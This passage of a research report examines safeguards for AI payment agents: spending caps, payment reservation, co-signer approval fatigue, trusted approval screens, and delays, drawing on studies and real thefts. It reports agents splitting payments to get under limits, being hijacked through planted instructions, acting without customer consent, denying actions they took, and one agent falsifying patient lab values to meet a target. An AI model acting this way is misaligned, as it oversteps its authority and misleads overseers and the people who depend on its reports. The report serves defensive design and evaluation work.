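If the scheme had only the $100 limit, an agent that made one payment a second could send $360,000 in an hour, or the whole balance if the account held less. Lowering the limit to $10 would reduce that to $36,000 an hour, still far more than a daily cap would allow. The limit on single payments offers very little protection against splitting, so the company should judge its exposure by the daily cap.

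A shorter window helps when the company can respond quickly. A cap of $500 every six hours allows the same daily total as a cap of $2,000 a day, but an agent can take only $500 if someone stops it within an hour. However, the company may have to approve ordinary payments on a busy morning. A longer window helps when theft goes unnoticed for weeks. The daily cap allows $60,000 over 30 days, while an additional cap of $10,000 per rolling 30 days would limit the loss to $10,000 in that period. A company can use several caps at once, and the lowest of the resulting limits applies.

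None of this restores the check that the agent avoided. In the worked scheme, a co-signer must approve any single payment above $1,000, but the agent can send $2,000 in smaller payments. The company could close that gap by lowering the daily cap to $1,000, but it would then have to approve more ordinary spending. It would be less disruptive to keep a running total for each payee and require a co-signer for any payment that takes the total above $1,000. The tenth $100 payment towards the $1,200 invoice would go through, and the eleventh would go to the co-signer. The total can cover a month, since few suppliers need a new payment every day.

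A limit on the total paid to each payee can't replace the overall cap, because an agent could spread its payments over several payees. With an allowlist of ten suppliers and a limit of $1,000 for each, it could send $10,000 in total.

### One cap for every agent and account

The ten agents in the table can lose ten times as much with separate caps as with a shared one. One planted instruction could cause all ten losses, because the agents may run on the same model and read the same supplier's website. An agent that is short of budget might also ask another agent to pay the rest. The Army covers this pattern by adding up purchases by several cardholders under one supervisor.

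The cap also has to cover every account and currency. Wang's policy engine keeps a separate total for each stablecoin on each blockchain, and Amazon's session budgets reset each session, so in both cases the real cap is the sum of the separate ones. A smart contract can't read what the company has spent on another blockchain, so a shared cap across several blockchains needs an outside service that records every payment and takes part in signing it. A company without such a service can keep the balances small, since the agents together can't spend more than their accounts hold.

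With a single shared cap, one hijacked or overactive agent can use up the day's $2,000 early in the morning and leave the other nine unable to buy anything without a co-signer. The company can prevent one agent from using up the total by keeping the shared cap and also giving each agent a smaller one, such as $500 a day.

Agents that start other agents need a rule for passing on money. *Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) describes a software library in which an agent that hands work to another must also hand over part of its own budget. The library subtracts that part from the first agent's allowance, so the two can't spend it twice. An early version accepted negative amounts, and subtracting one increased the first agent's allowance. Sikaroudi has fixed this, but it shows how a simple arithmetic error can defeat a cap.

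### Reserving money before payment

A shared cap also fails if two payments can be approved against the same remaining budget. Wang's engine avoids this by checking the budget and reserving the money in one step, and *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes a ledger that does the same. In the paper's example, an agent may spend $25,000 a month, and two requests for $4,000 arrive at once when only $5,000 remains. The ledger takes the requests one at a time, reserves $4,000 for one and refuses the other. The example illustrates the design but doesn't test it, and Blackburn and colleagues are executives of ChainIT, the company behind the protocol.

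The ledger also reserves money for payments that are waiting for a person's approval. Otherwise, a manager could approve a payment at noon after other payments had used up the budget at eleven. The reservation ends when the payment goes through, somebody cancels it, or it expires.

A payment whose outcome is unknown is harder to handle. *TrustBound* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) describes a travel business whose agent requests a $200 hotel payment. The payment provider doesn't reply in time, so the business pauses the agent. This stops new requests, but the $200 may have gone out already, or it may still be in the provider's queue and go out minutes later. If the business returned the $200 to the budget now, another agent could spend it and the total could end up $200 over the cap. The money should stay reserved until the provider confirms either that it has paid or that it never will.

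Nandi and colleagues describe a procedure for making a final account of a group of payments. The payment service records each payment before authorizing it. To stop the agent, the service blocks new payments, waits until none of the recorded ones can still go through, and then collects the results. Nandi and colleagues proved that this accounts for every payment, and checked the proof in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. If the cap counts each payment when the service reserves the money, late payments are already in the total, so the bound on the loss still holds.

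The proof assumes that every payment passes through the service. If the company has forgotten a second key or an old permission to withdraw tokens, payments made with it don't appear in the service's records. Nandi and colleagues show that the records can look exactly the same with and without such a payment. A company should therefore list and close every other route to the money before relying on a cap.

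### What agents do when a rule is in the way

A cap on total spending protects the company whether or not its agent would split payments. How often agents would split them still matters, because it determines how risky a per-payment limit is without a cap. Several studies measure whether agents break spending or approval rules. They differ in whether someone told the agent to break the rule, pressured it, or simply gave it a task.

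Attackers can fairly often make agents break financial rules. In *FinVault*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 856 attacks on agents in simulated financial jobs such as approving loans and reviewing payments. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent took a forbidden action, not if it wrote something improper. Success rates ranged from 6.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 50.0% for Qwen3-Max. Newer models have since replaced both, but an attacker who can make an agent approve a fraudulent claim could presumably also get it to split a payment to stay under a limit.

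Ordinary pressure from a user can be enough to make an agent break a rule. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had 12 models act as a company's purchasing assistant. An environmental regulation required certified suppliers for purchases above $1,000, and these suppliers cost nearly twice as much as the others. Across different wordings of the rule and different fines, the models chose a certified supplier between 43.5% and 89.5% of the time. When the prompt only mentioned the regulation and a small, unlikely fine, and the employee claimed to face a deadline, no model complied more than 9% of the time. Adding an instruction to obey the law whatever the user asked brought only one model back to 100% compliance.

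Ten of the twelve models were open-weight, and the other two were Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, so the exact rates may not carry over to the strongest agents. The deadline result is still worrying for tiered schemes, because an urgent invoice and an absent co-signer would give an agent a reason to split a payment. But the experiment can't show whether an agent would do so, because although the rule had a $1,000 threshold, the agent could only choose a supplier, not divide the order.

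Sikaroudi tested whether a simulated airline's agent would follow a rule to get an explicit "yes" from the customer before changing a booking. Some simulated customers refused to say it at first and told the agent to stop asking. Under this pressure, an agent using Claude Haiku 5.5 made changes without a "yes" in 29 of 128 runs, and one using the older gpt-4.1 did so in 13 of 50. With cooperative customers, the Haiku agent made no unconfirmed changes in 50 tasks. When Sikaroudi's library withheld the tools for changing a booking until the customer said "yes", violations fell to zero even under pressure. That result was almost guaranteed because the library and the scoring used the same test for a "yes", so the violations by agents without the library are more informative.

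Pressure made less difference in a simulated bank. Huyut (2026), in *The Harness Is the Model*, ran four open models through 3,120 conversations. The models broke the bank's rules in 8.8% of conversations without pressure and 9.7% with an impatient customer and a reminder about satisfaction scores, a difference that could be due to chance. Most violations occurred in two situations that involved working out dates, so many look like mistakes rather than attempts to get round a rule.

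One of Huyut's cases resembles splitting by an agent, but there the customer divided the request and the agent only had to add up the amounts. The bank let the agent refund up to €50 in fees per conversation, and the customer asked for two refunds that were each within the limit but together exceeded it. Across all the refund cases, the agents acted correctly 87% to 96% of the time, depending on the software around the model. Huyut recommends leaving cumulative limits to ordinary code. In about 26% of the violations, the agent denied to the customer that it had taken the action, so a company should look for splitting in the payment records and not in the agent's account of what it did.

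*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence about agents that break rules on their own initiative. The researchers gave 12 models 40 workplace tasks in which the agent could meet a target only, or most easily, by breaking a rule. One version of each task told the agent to meet the target, while the other only mentioned it. Even in the second version, the share of runs with a serious violation ranged from zero for Claude Opus 4.7 to 56.4% for Grok 4.20.

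One violation resembles the Czech contracts. An agent running on MiniMax-M2.7 had to invite at least 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 had laboratory results within the cutoff of 10.0. Another 25 had a result of 10.5. The agent called these data errors and overwrote them with values below the cutoff. It had been ordered to reach the number, so its behaviour wasn't unprompted, but nobody had suggested falsifying the records.

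None of these studies measures whether an agent will split a payment when nobody suggests it, and Uchibeke's contest with bank agents didn't test splitting at all. The studies make unprompted splitting plausible, at least for some models under a deadline, but they give no basis for estimating how often it happens. Li and colleagues' results also varied so much between models that a rate measured for one would be a poor guide to another's.

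### How often software notices splitting

A company can also try to detect splitting from the pattern of payments. Srivastava and Paul (2026) tested how well this works in *Agentic Commerce Bench*. They generated simulated payment histories based on statistics from 1,647 real service operations and 1,068 real payments, and added 20 kinds of fraud or misconduct. Each simulated agent's limit was between 2.5 and 12 times its typical payment, so a detector couldn't succeed by looking for one fixed amount.

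The detector could send at most about 10% of honest activity to a reviewer. Srivastava and Paul set its thresholds using only honest payments. In the test, it flagged 6.5% of honest sessions.

| Pattern | Share of sessions flagged |
|---|---|
| Payment over the agent's limit | 0.90 |
| Payments that ratchet upwards | 0.89 |
| Splitting | 0.53 |
| Payments in unusually quick succession | 0.11 |
| A genuine seller overcharging | 0.03 |
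| Rotating payees | 0.00 |
| Honest activity | 0.065 |

The detector found about half of the splitting, but none of the cases in which an agent rotated payments among several payees. With only around 30 sessions of each kind, the margin of error is about 19 percentage points, so the true detection rate for splitting could be from about a third to nearly three-quarters. The detector missed almost all overcharging because honest prices also vary. Dishonest sellers added 15% to 70%, but about one in seven honest purchases also cost at least 15% more than the quoted price.

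These rates would leave reviewers with many false alarms. Suppose an agent splits payments in 10 of 1,000 sessions. The detector would flag about five of those ten and 64 of the other 990, so only about one alarm in 13 would be genuine. Srivastava and Paul also found that a human review costs far more than a typical payment at this scale, so a company would have to review an agent's overall record instead of each flagged payment.

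Reading the agent's stated reasoning helps in some cases, but the choice of tool matters. The detector flagged 72% of sessions in which an agent wrote down a plan to evade a control. A widely used scanner for jailbreaks (prompts that make a model ignore its safety training) gave a score of zero to a sentence announcing a plan to split a payment, while a language model gave the same sentence 0.95 out of 1. The language model also wrongly flagged 13.3% of legitimate reasoning, and an agent can split a payment without announcing it.

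Srivastava and Paul work for Gordon AI and wrote both the simulated attacks and the detector. Their attacks didn't adapt to the detector, as a real attacker's would, so the detection rates may be too high. A cap stops every split that would exceed it, including those that rotate payees, without needing to recognise the pattern. Detection is mainly useful for the smaller splits that stay under the cap. An allowlist also limits rotation, because the agent can't add payees itself.

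### An experiment that would settle it

Researchers could use equipment they already have to measure whether an agent splits payments without being prompted. They would give the agent a simulated account, a tool that can make any number of payments, and a genuine invoice for $1,200. The software would refuse any single payment above $1,000 without a co-signer, and the co-signer would not respond for several hours. The instructions would not mention paying in parts. Researchers would then check the payment record to see whether the agent waited, reported the problem, or paid the supplier in pieces.

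Some suppliers accept instalments, so the researchers would need to know how often the agent pays in parts for reasons unrelated to the limit. They could test the agent on the same invoice with no limit, and on an $800 invoice with the limit in place. If the agent split payments only when the invoice exceeded the limit, that would be an attempt to avoid the limit.

Further versions would change one thing at a time. One would add a deadline, since that had the largest effect in Okamoto and colleagues' study. Another would state that splitting is forbidden, to distinguish an agent that misunderstands the limit from one that disregards it. A third would tell the agent to split the payment, to confirm that it can. The researchers should also record whether the agent tells its principal what it did, because a company can much more easily correct an agent that reports twelve payments than one that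 reports them as a single purchase.

The number of tasks matters as much as the design. If an agent never splits a payment in 300 independent tasks, its true splitting rate on similar tasks is below about 1% with 95% confidence. Those tasks should involve different suppliers, amounts and reasons for the limit, because 300 repetitions of one invoice would mostly measure the agent's response to that invoice. The researchers would also have to test each model and each new version separately. If capable models almost never split payments, even under a deadline, companies would need aggregate caps mainly against attackers and errors. If they split payments in even a few percent of tasks, a per-payment limit without an aggregate cap would fail in ordinary use.

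## Do second signers notice bad payments?

When a payment is split into smaller ones, a cap on total spending sends whatever exceeds the cap to a co-signer. This protects the money only if the co-signer refuses bad payments. The earlier comparison of delays and signatures used an invented figure for this, a 90% refusal rate. Existing measurements come from coding, office tasks and simulated shopping, and most are much lower than 90%.

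One suspected reason second signers miss bad payments is approval fatigue, the loss of attention in people who have to approve many requests. Someone who has approved forty good payments in a row has little reason to expect the next one to be bad.

### One dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest study. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask the user's permission before it runs a command. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

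Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. Anthropic also gave the commands to auto mode, an AI reviewer that checks each action in place of the user. Auto mode blocked 937 of them, or 89%.

| | AI reviewer blocked | AI reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The AI reviewer's refusal rate did not change. Fatigue could explain the drop, but the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking faster than the others from the start.

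The study tested coding commands, not payments. A payee and an amount are easier to understand than a command. The testers also had nothing of their own at stake, so an office manager who will have to explain a $6,000 payment might read more carefully. But the commands were clearly dangerous, while a good forged invoice looks ordinary. Anthropic sells Claude Code, including the reviewer, and published the results to explain why it was making the reviewer the default. It still recommends that people check high-stakes changes themselves.

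In Anthropic's usage data, users reject only 3% of single permission prompts but 39% of the plans in which Claude sets out what it intends to do. Neither figure measures how often users catch bad requests, since most commands are safe and users may reject a sound plan because they want something else. But the difference suggests that people think harder about a request that covers a whole piece of work. That is a reason to have the treasurer sign a mandate for the month's purchases instead of approving each payment.

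Many users also stop the prompts. Anthropic reports that 62% have either switched off permission checks at some point or told the software not to ask again about shell commands, the text commands that control a computer. A co-signer tired of requests might similarly raise the limit, which is another reason to require two people to approve that change.

### Showing what a request adds up to

A co-signer can read every request carefully and still miss a problem that can't be seen in any single request. For example, the eleventh $100 payment to one supplier looks just like the first. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a better approval screen helps with this kind of problem. In one of its examples, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some supplier invoices, but text planted in a vendor's note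 leads the agent to copy the full invoices into a file. When the agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor, the recipient and the file name both look fine.

Eighty volunteers each made 12 decisions, 960 in total, about email, documents and procurement. Half the requests broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer saw one of four screens.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
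|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with a statement of their combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The benefit of the last step, stating the combined effect, is uncertain. After adjustment, it reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8.

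Even with the plainest screen, these volunteers refused 45% of the unsafe requests, over three times the rate among Anthropic's testers. One likely reason is that half of the requests were bad, so the volunteers soon had grounds for suspicion. If one payment in 500 is bad, a co-signer sees hundreds of good payments for each bad one. The people and the tasks also differed, so the two studies can't show how much of the gap comes from the rarity of bad requests.

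For payments, the results favour a screen that shows the original order, earlier payments towards the same invoice and the running total for the supplier. Software has to find those facts first. In a separate test, Hossain and colleagues' monitor, which tracks earlier steps, detected 107 of 120 violations. It reported missing evidence for six others and gave no warning about the remaining seven.

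### People who write their own rules

If people approve too much because they get too many requests, they could settle some decisions in advance. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who had no professional software background. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the day's tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as buying travel insurance nobody had requested.

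One group approved or refused every action. For the second group, an AI model let eight harmless actions through and sent the other ten to each participant. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, including spending money.

The group with rules blocked the smallest share of unrequested actions, 20.1 percentage points less than the group that decided on every action (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). Its participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, including 31 of the 35 about money, so the requests came back to them. They approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they saw. The day included two small purchases.

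| Unrequested purchase | Approved by people who decided on every action | Approved by people with an AI reviewer | Approved by people with their own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| $12 travel insurance | 12 of 34 (35%) | 22 of 44 (50%) | 19 of 31 (61%) |
| $25 airport lounge pass | 11 of 34 (32%) | 17 of 44 (39%) | 19 of 31 (61%) |

Fatigue doesn't explain this result, because the people with rules saw fewer prompts, an average of 10.9 against 18. Perhaps they assumed that their rules had already removed the bad requests, but the study can't show why they approved more. The last column also covers only people whose rule for spending was "ask".

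Some participants may have wanted the insurance, since the money wasn't real and the purchase was plausible. But Yan also asked them beforehand what the agent should be allowed to do. Participants later received 56 requests for actions they had said the agent should never take, and they approved 24 of them.

The "ask" rule works like the top tier of the worked scheme, which sends payments above $1,000 to a co-signer. It leaves the whole decision to the co-signer, whereas an allowlist settles part of it in advance.

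### The arithmetic of a second reviewer

A company that doubts its co-signer could add another. Suppose each reviewer misses 86.4% of bad payments, as Anthropic's testers did with dangerous commands, and their mistakes are independent. Two reviewers would both miss a bad payment 0.864 × 0.864 = 74.6% of the time, so together they would catch about 25%. Three would catch about 35%, and it would take 16 to reach 90%. A second signature catches a larger share of the payments the first reviewer missed when reviewers are careful. If each caught 90% alone, two would catch 99%.

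Real reviewers are rarely independent. If each misses a share *m* of bad payments and their mistakes have a correlation of *ρ*, the chance that both miss one is

*m*² + *ρ* × *m* × (1 − *m*).

If the two reviewers' mistakes are uncorrelated, the pair catches the 25% above. At a correlation of 0.3, the pair catches about 22%. At 1, both reviewers always make the same mistakes, so the second adds nothing. Some correlation is likely, because colleagues share training, screens and opinions about which suppliers are reliable.

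The second signature can also make each person less careful. A manager who sees that the treasurer has approved a payment may only glance at it, while the treasurer may have relied on the manager to check. If both checked only as well as Anthropic's testers did after 50 prompts, they would together catch just under 10% of bad payments, a smaller share than a single reviewer would catch at the study's average rate.

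In Anthropic's figures, testers refused six, or about 5%, of the 116 dangerous commands that the AI reviewer allowed. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 dangerous commands, compared with 937 for the AI alone. If the testers' mistakes had been independent of the AI's, they would have refused about 16 of the 116. Some commands were probably harder for both to recognise. A human co-signer will add more by checking something the software can't.

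### Three approvals for a mistaken payment

On 11 August 2020, Citibank sent almost $900 million to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon after three people had approved the transaction. The bank administered a loan to Revlon and had meant to pay them only about $7.8 million in interest.

Judge Jesse Furman explained the mistake in his February 2021 ruling. To make the interest payment, staff had to enter it in the bank's software as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan, then direct the principal, the sum Revlon had borrowed, to an internal account so that it would stay in the bank. This meant filling in three fields, but the person who entered the payment filled in only one. A second person checked the entry, and a Citibank manager gave the final approval. All three people believed one field was enough.

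The software warned that money would leave the bank but didn't give the amount. The interest was supposed to leave the bank, so nothing about the warning seemed wrong. The second and third people to approve the payment shared the first person's misunderstanding. If the screen had shown that about $900 million was going out, each of the three would have had a chance to notice the mistake.

Lenders who had received about $385 million agreed to return it, according to the law firm Choate (2022), but others refused to give back more than $500 million. The trial court let them keep it, but an appeals court overturned that decision in September 2022. Citibank settled with all ten remaining lenders that December, ending the dispute (Law360, *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers*, 2020). Recovery took more than two years even though Citibank knew who had the money and could sue them. A company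 that sends stablecoins to a stranger's address may be unable to identify or sue the recipient.

### Signers who saw a different transaction

On 21 February 2025, thieves took more than $1.4 billion from one of the multisig accounts at Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) reports that at least three people had to approve each transaction, and that the thieves got the approvals by making the signers' screens show false information.

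The signers thought they were making a routine transfer from Bybit's cold wallet, which keeps its keys offline, to a wallet for more frequent use. Blockworks' *$1.4B Bybit hack raises questions over Safe’s transaction security* quotes Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, as saying that all the signers saw a screen with "the correct address". CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis* explains that the screen displayed a legitimate transaction while the signing device received different data. The signatures authorised replacing the program that controlled the cold wallet with one that let the thieves empty it.

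Bybit used wallet software from Safe, whose multisig accounts several of the schemes above rely on. The security firm Sygnia traced the attack to a Safe developer's computer, according to The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine*. CryptoSlate's *Bybit exploit tied to Safe developer machine vulnerability* reports that Safe's own inquiry reached the same conclusion. The malicious code affected only Bybit's wallets, according to the Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist*, so Safe's other customers had no strange transactions to report.

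The multisig worked as designed, because it received enough valid signatures for the exact transaction it carried out. More signers looking at the same altered screen would have made the same mistake. A single signer who decoded the transaction on a separate system could have noticed the change and refused to sign.

An AI agent creates a similar risk if it writes the approval request. A hijacked agent can mislead the office manager by describing a payment to a thief as the usual payment to a supplier, without breaking into a wallet company's computers.

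### Tying an approval to one payment

The remedy is to make each approval valid for only one payee and amount, and to show the signer both through a system that the agent can't alter. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) already requires much of this when people pay online, under the name "dynamic linking".

Where the rule applies, the payer must see the amount and the payee. The payer's approval produces a code that works only for that amount and payee, and any change to either cancels the code. The payment company must also protect the information on the payer's screen from tampering. Under a separate article, the company may accept each code only once.

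Suppose the office manager approves $6,000 for an equipment supplier. If the agent then changes the payee or raises the amount to $60,000, the code no longer works. The agent also can't reuse the code to pay the invoice twice. Bybit's signatures had the first protection, since each was valid for only one transaction, but its signers lacked a trustworthy screen.

The European Banking Authority has confirmed that the regulation doesn't prescribe a technical solution, and that the payer's own device need not compute the code. National authorities can exempt payment processes reserved for businesses if those processes are at least as secure. A company should therefore check what its bank provides. If it runs its own multisig, it has to arrange the protection itself.

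When a payer approves several payments together, the regulation ties the code to the total and the list of payees, but doesn't mention the amount for each payee. A company that approves invoices in batches to reduce fatigue should tie the approval to every line. Otherwise, a hijacked agent could move money from one listed supplier to another without changing the total.

Dynamic linking doesn't help if the screen accurately displays a forged invoice and the manager approves it. New EU payment rules include provisions on verifying the payee, which can reveal that an account doesn't belong to the supplier on the invoice. The Council, which represents the member states, adopted its position on the rules on 29 October 2026 (Berryman, 2026, *Two EU sites, two clocks*). The payee provisions would apply 27 months after the law enters into force, according to Mondaq's *PSD3 and PSR final compromise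 texts published*.

### Letting trusted software describe the request

Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, applied the same idea to AI agents. They built a gateway for step-up authorisation, an extra check that applies only to risky actions. The agent submits an action to the gateway, which runs on a separate machine. The gateway writes a description, called a card, from the action's actual details and sends it to the user's phone. If the user approves, the phone signs a hash of those details. The gateway then executes the stored action and refuses any altered version that the agent submits later.

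The researchers tested how much the card matters by having 15 language models from nine companies act as approvers for 23 harmful requests and 11 harmless ones. In the harmful requests, a compromised agent asked for something that differed from the user's task, and its description often hid the difference. The models caught 30% of the harmful requests when they read only the agent's description and 98% when they read the trusted card. Every model improved, and the lowest score with the card was 90%.

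The models had little chance of spotting harmful requests from the agent's description alone. In one case, a harmful request and a harmless one had identical descriptions, so no reviewer a company could choose would have told them apart.

The card also led the models to refuse 16% of the harmless requests, compared with none when they were given the agent's description. Most of those refusals came from a flaw in the test, which used placeholder text instead of a real message. Without them, the rate would have been about 2%.

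Kodathala and colleagues simulated several kinds of human approver, using assumed error rates. No people took part, so the results don't show that a human co-signer would read the card. One kind of simulated approver believed the agent's explanation whenever it was visible. Attacks on that approver succeeded 54% of the time even with the trusted card, because the card also displayed the explanation. Removing the explanation cut this to 5%. The language models made almost the same decisions with or without the explanation. It would be safer to hide the agent's explanation from a human co-signer until they have read the payment details.

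The gateway only partly solved the problem of an agent that keeps asking for approval. Even with limits on the number of requests, attacks in which a compromised agent sent many requests still succeeded against a simulated person 45% to 60% of the time. Existing software for building agents may offer less protection. None of the seven products where the researchers could measure this limited how many approvals an agent could request within one run. A company should set such a limit itself and lock the agent out after repeated refusals. It should also monitor how many requests its own rules produce, because approvers' fatigue affects where the payment limit should be.

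The researchers designed both the gateway and the attacks, and the simulated attackers didn't adapt to the defence. But a company could test the central finding cheaply by showing its own reviewers some past payments, first as the agent described them and then as the payment system recorded them.

### Testing co-signers on real payments

Researchers could directly measure how often second signers notice bad payments by planting some in the ordinary approval queues of several companies. Finance staff would agree in advance to occasional tests without knowing when they would come. Each planted request would look like the company's usual payments but have one thing wrong, such as an invoice the company had already paid, an extra zero, an unfamiliar account for a known supplier, or goods nobody had ordered. Approving the request would send a real payment to an account the company controlled,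 so the company would not lose the money.

Anthropic's figures don't show whether attention fell or the fastest clickers saw more prompts. To tell these apart, researchers would place the bad payments at random points in the day and compare each co-signer only with their own earlier decisions.

The study should also vary how often bad payments appear. Some co-signers might see one bad payment in 20 and others one in 200, with the same mix of errors. If those who saw fewer bad payments caught a much smaller share of them, studies in which half of the requests are bad would greatly overstate how well co-signers catch them. The study would also compare the trusted card with the agent's description, and two signers with one. Where there are two, the researchers should record each person's decision separately to show how often both miss the same payment.

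Refusals of good payments matter as well, because a co-signer could catch every bad payment by refusing all payments. The researchers should record how long each decision took and whether the co-signer looked up the order or phoned the supplier.

About 400 planted payments would be enough to estimate a catch rate to within five percentage points. If one payment in 200 is planted, the study would need 80,000 payments, or a year's work for 16 co-signers who each handle 20 a day. It would need more co-signers than that, since one careless person could account for many of the misses. Companies that already process payments at this scale could run the study with little extra equipment and learn which of their co-signers need fewer requests or a better screen.

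## Do delays give anyone time to stop a bad payment?

If a co-signer approves a bad payment without reading it, a delay gives the company one more chance to cancel it. The 50% cancellation rate in the earlier cost comparison was invented, and neither banks nor blockchain projects seem to have published a real one. The best evidence comes from individual cases, mostly large ones.

### Two days to undo a $24 million transfer

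On 24 July 2024, a group called the Golden Boys asked the token holders who govern Compound, a lending service, to put 499,000 of its COMP tokens into an investment vault for a year (Proposal 289; Compound, *Trust Setup for DAO investment into GoldCOMP*, 2024). Two earlier requests had failed, one for only 92,000 COMP (Rekt, *The Humpy Dance*). Proposal 289 passed on 28 July with 51.84% of the vote (Haig, *Compound Community Accuses Notorious Whale Of Engineering Governance Attack*). The tokens were worth about $24 million, and critics feared they would give the group's leader, known only as Humpy, enough votes to influence later decisions.

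The transfer still had to wait two days in Compound's timelock. Opponents drafted counter-proposals, but each needed its own vote. Proposal 289 had taken four days from submission to approval. At that pace, a counter-proposal submitted on 28 July would have passed on 1 August and taken effect on 3 August, but the tokens could have left on 30 July.

The Golden Boys then agreed to withdraw the proposal in exchange for a product that would pay COMP holders for locking up their tokens, according to Unchained's *Compound governance attackers agree to cancel proposal in exchange for staking product*. Compound's records list Proposal 289 as cancelled.

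The delay therefore protected the money by giving the two sides time to bargain. Bargaining worked because the Golden Boys were a known group with something to gain from a deal. A thief who has hijacked a company's agent has no reason to cancel a payment, so the company needs someone of its own who can cancel it before the delay ends.

### A day's notice and no notice

Beanstalk, a stablecoin project on Ethereum, also made proposals public before they could take effect. In April 2022 an attacker submitted one that would hand over its users' assets, then waited out a 24-hour window, according to CertiK's *Revisiting Beanstalk Farms Exploit*. Nobody stopped the proposal, and on 17 April, Easter Sunday, the attacker took about $77 million of those assets, according to Beanstalk Farms' *Beanstalk Governance Exploit* (2022).

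The attacker won the vote with a flash loan, which a borrower takes out and repays within a single transaction. In that transaction, the attacker could borrow the voting power, approve the proposal and take the assets. Anyone who had looked at the proposal that morning would have seen that it lacked the votes to pass. Compound's two-day delay came after the vote, when it was clear that the transfer would happen unless somebody acted.

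A company would make the same mistake as Beanstalk if it started the delay when the agent proposes a payment and let the co-signer approve it at any time before the delay ends. A thief with the co-signer's key could wait until the last second to sign, leaving almost no time to stop the payment. The delay should start with the final approval.

Drift, a trading platform on the Solana blockchain, had no delay in place when an attacker took control of it on 1 April 2026. The company put the theft at about $280 million, according to Bloomberg's *A $280 Million Crypto Hack Exposes a Human Weak Link in DeFi* (2026). Blockaid's *$285M Gone* reports that around 27 March, Drift had moved its administrative powers to a new account with a timelock of zero seconds and five signers, any two of whom could act. Blockaid sells an automated co-signer, so it has an interest in how people explain the theft.

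By 30 March the attacker had obtained approvals from two of the five signers. Solana transactions normally expire within minutes, but a feature called a durable nonce let the attacker keep the signed approvals and use them later. The attacker then used two transactions in quick succession to approve and carry out the transfer of control. As at Bybit, valid signatures took effect immediately.

A delay might have helped here. According to Four Pillars' *Reflections on the Drift Protocol Exploit*, Drift's staff had made a routine test withdrawal about a minute before the attack, so people were at work. Even an hour would have given them a chance to see that control of the platform was about to pass to an outsider. To stop it, they would also have needed a way to cancel the change without the two compromised signers.

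### Thieves who chose the weekend

The theft from Bangladesh's central bank in 2016 shows that a long delay does little good if the people who could act are away. On the night of Thursday 4 February, thieves who had broken into the bank's computers began ordering transfers of almost $1 billion from its account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. They also disabled the printer that recorded the bank's transfers.

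Friday and Saturday are the weekend in Bangladesh. By the time Bangladesh Bank's staff worked out what had happened, the New York Fed was closed for its own weekend. The Fed had blocked most of the payment orders, but $81 million had reached accounts in Manila, where Monday was a Lunar New Year holiday. The Manila bank didn't act on Bangladesh Bank's request to stop the payments until Tuesday, when nearly all the money was gone.

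More than four days had passed since the first order. The bank had no working alert, and the offices that could have stopped the money were closed on different days. Another $20 million, sent to Sri Lanka, came back after a bank on the route, which was open and could read the payment's details, queried a misspelt name.

A company that can only ask the recipient's bank to freeze the money has to allow for that bank's holidays as well as its own.

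### Payment holds in Britain and Singapore

A timelock delays every payment sent through it. Banks in Britain and Singapore delay only payments that look suspicious.

British firms must normally deliver a payment by the end of the next business day. Since 30 October 2024 they have been able to take longer if they find reasonable grounds to suspect fraud by someone other than the payer, as the Regulatory Policy Committee's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* explains. The limit is four business days, according to *FG24/6*, guidance from Britain's financial regulator, the FCA.

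Singapore's rule started on 15 October 2025. Seven large banks hold or reject payments that would take more than half of an account's balance within 24 hours, according to the Association of Banks in Singapore's *Banks to launch enhanced safeguards from 15 October 2025* (2025).

| | Britain | Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a hold | The firm has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud | More than half the balance leaves an account of at least S$50,000 within 24 hours |
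| Longest hold | Four business days | 24 hours |
| Who decides | The firm, after making enquiries | The customer, who can cancel |
| If the customer does nothing | The firm can still refuse the payment | A held payment goes out |

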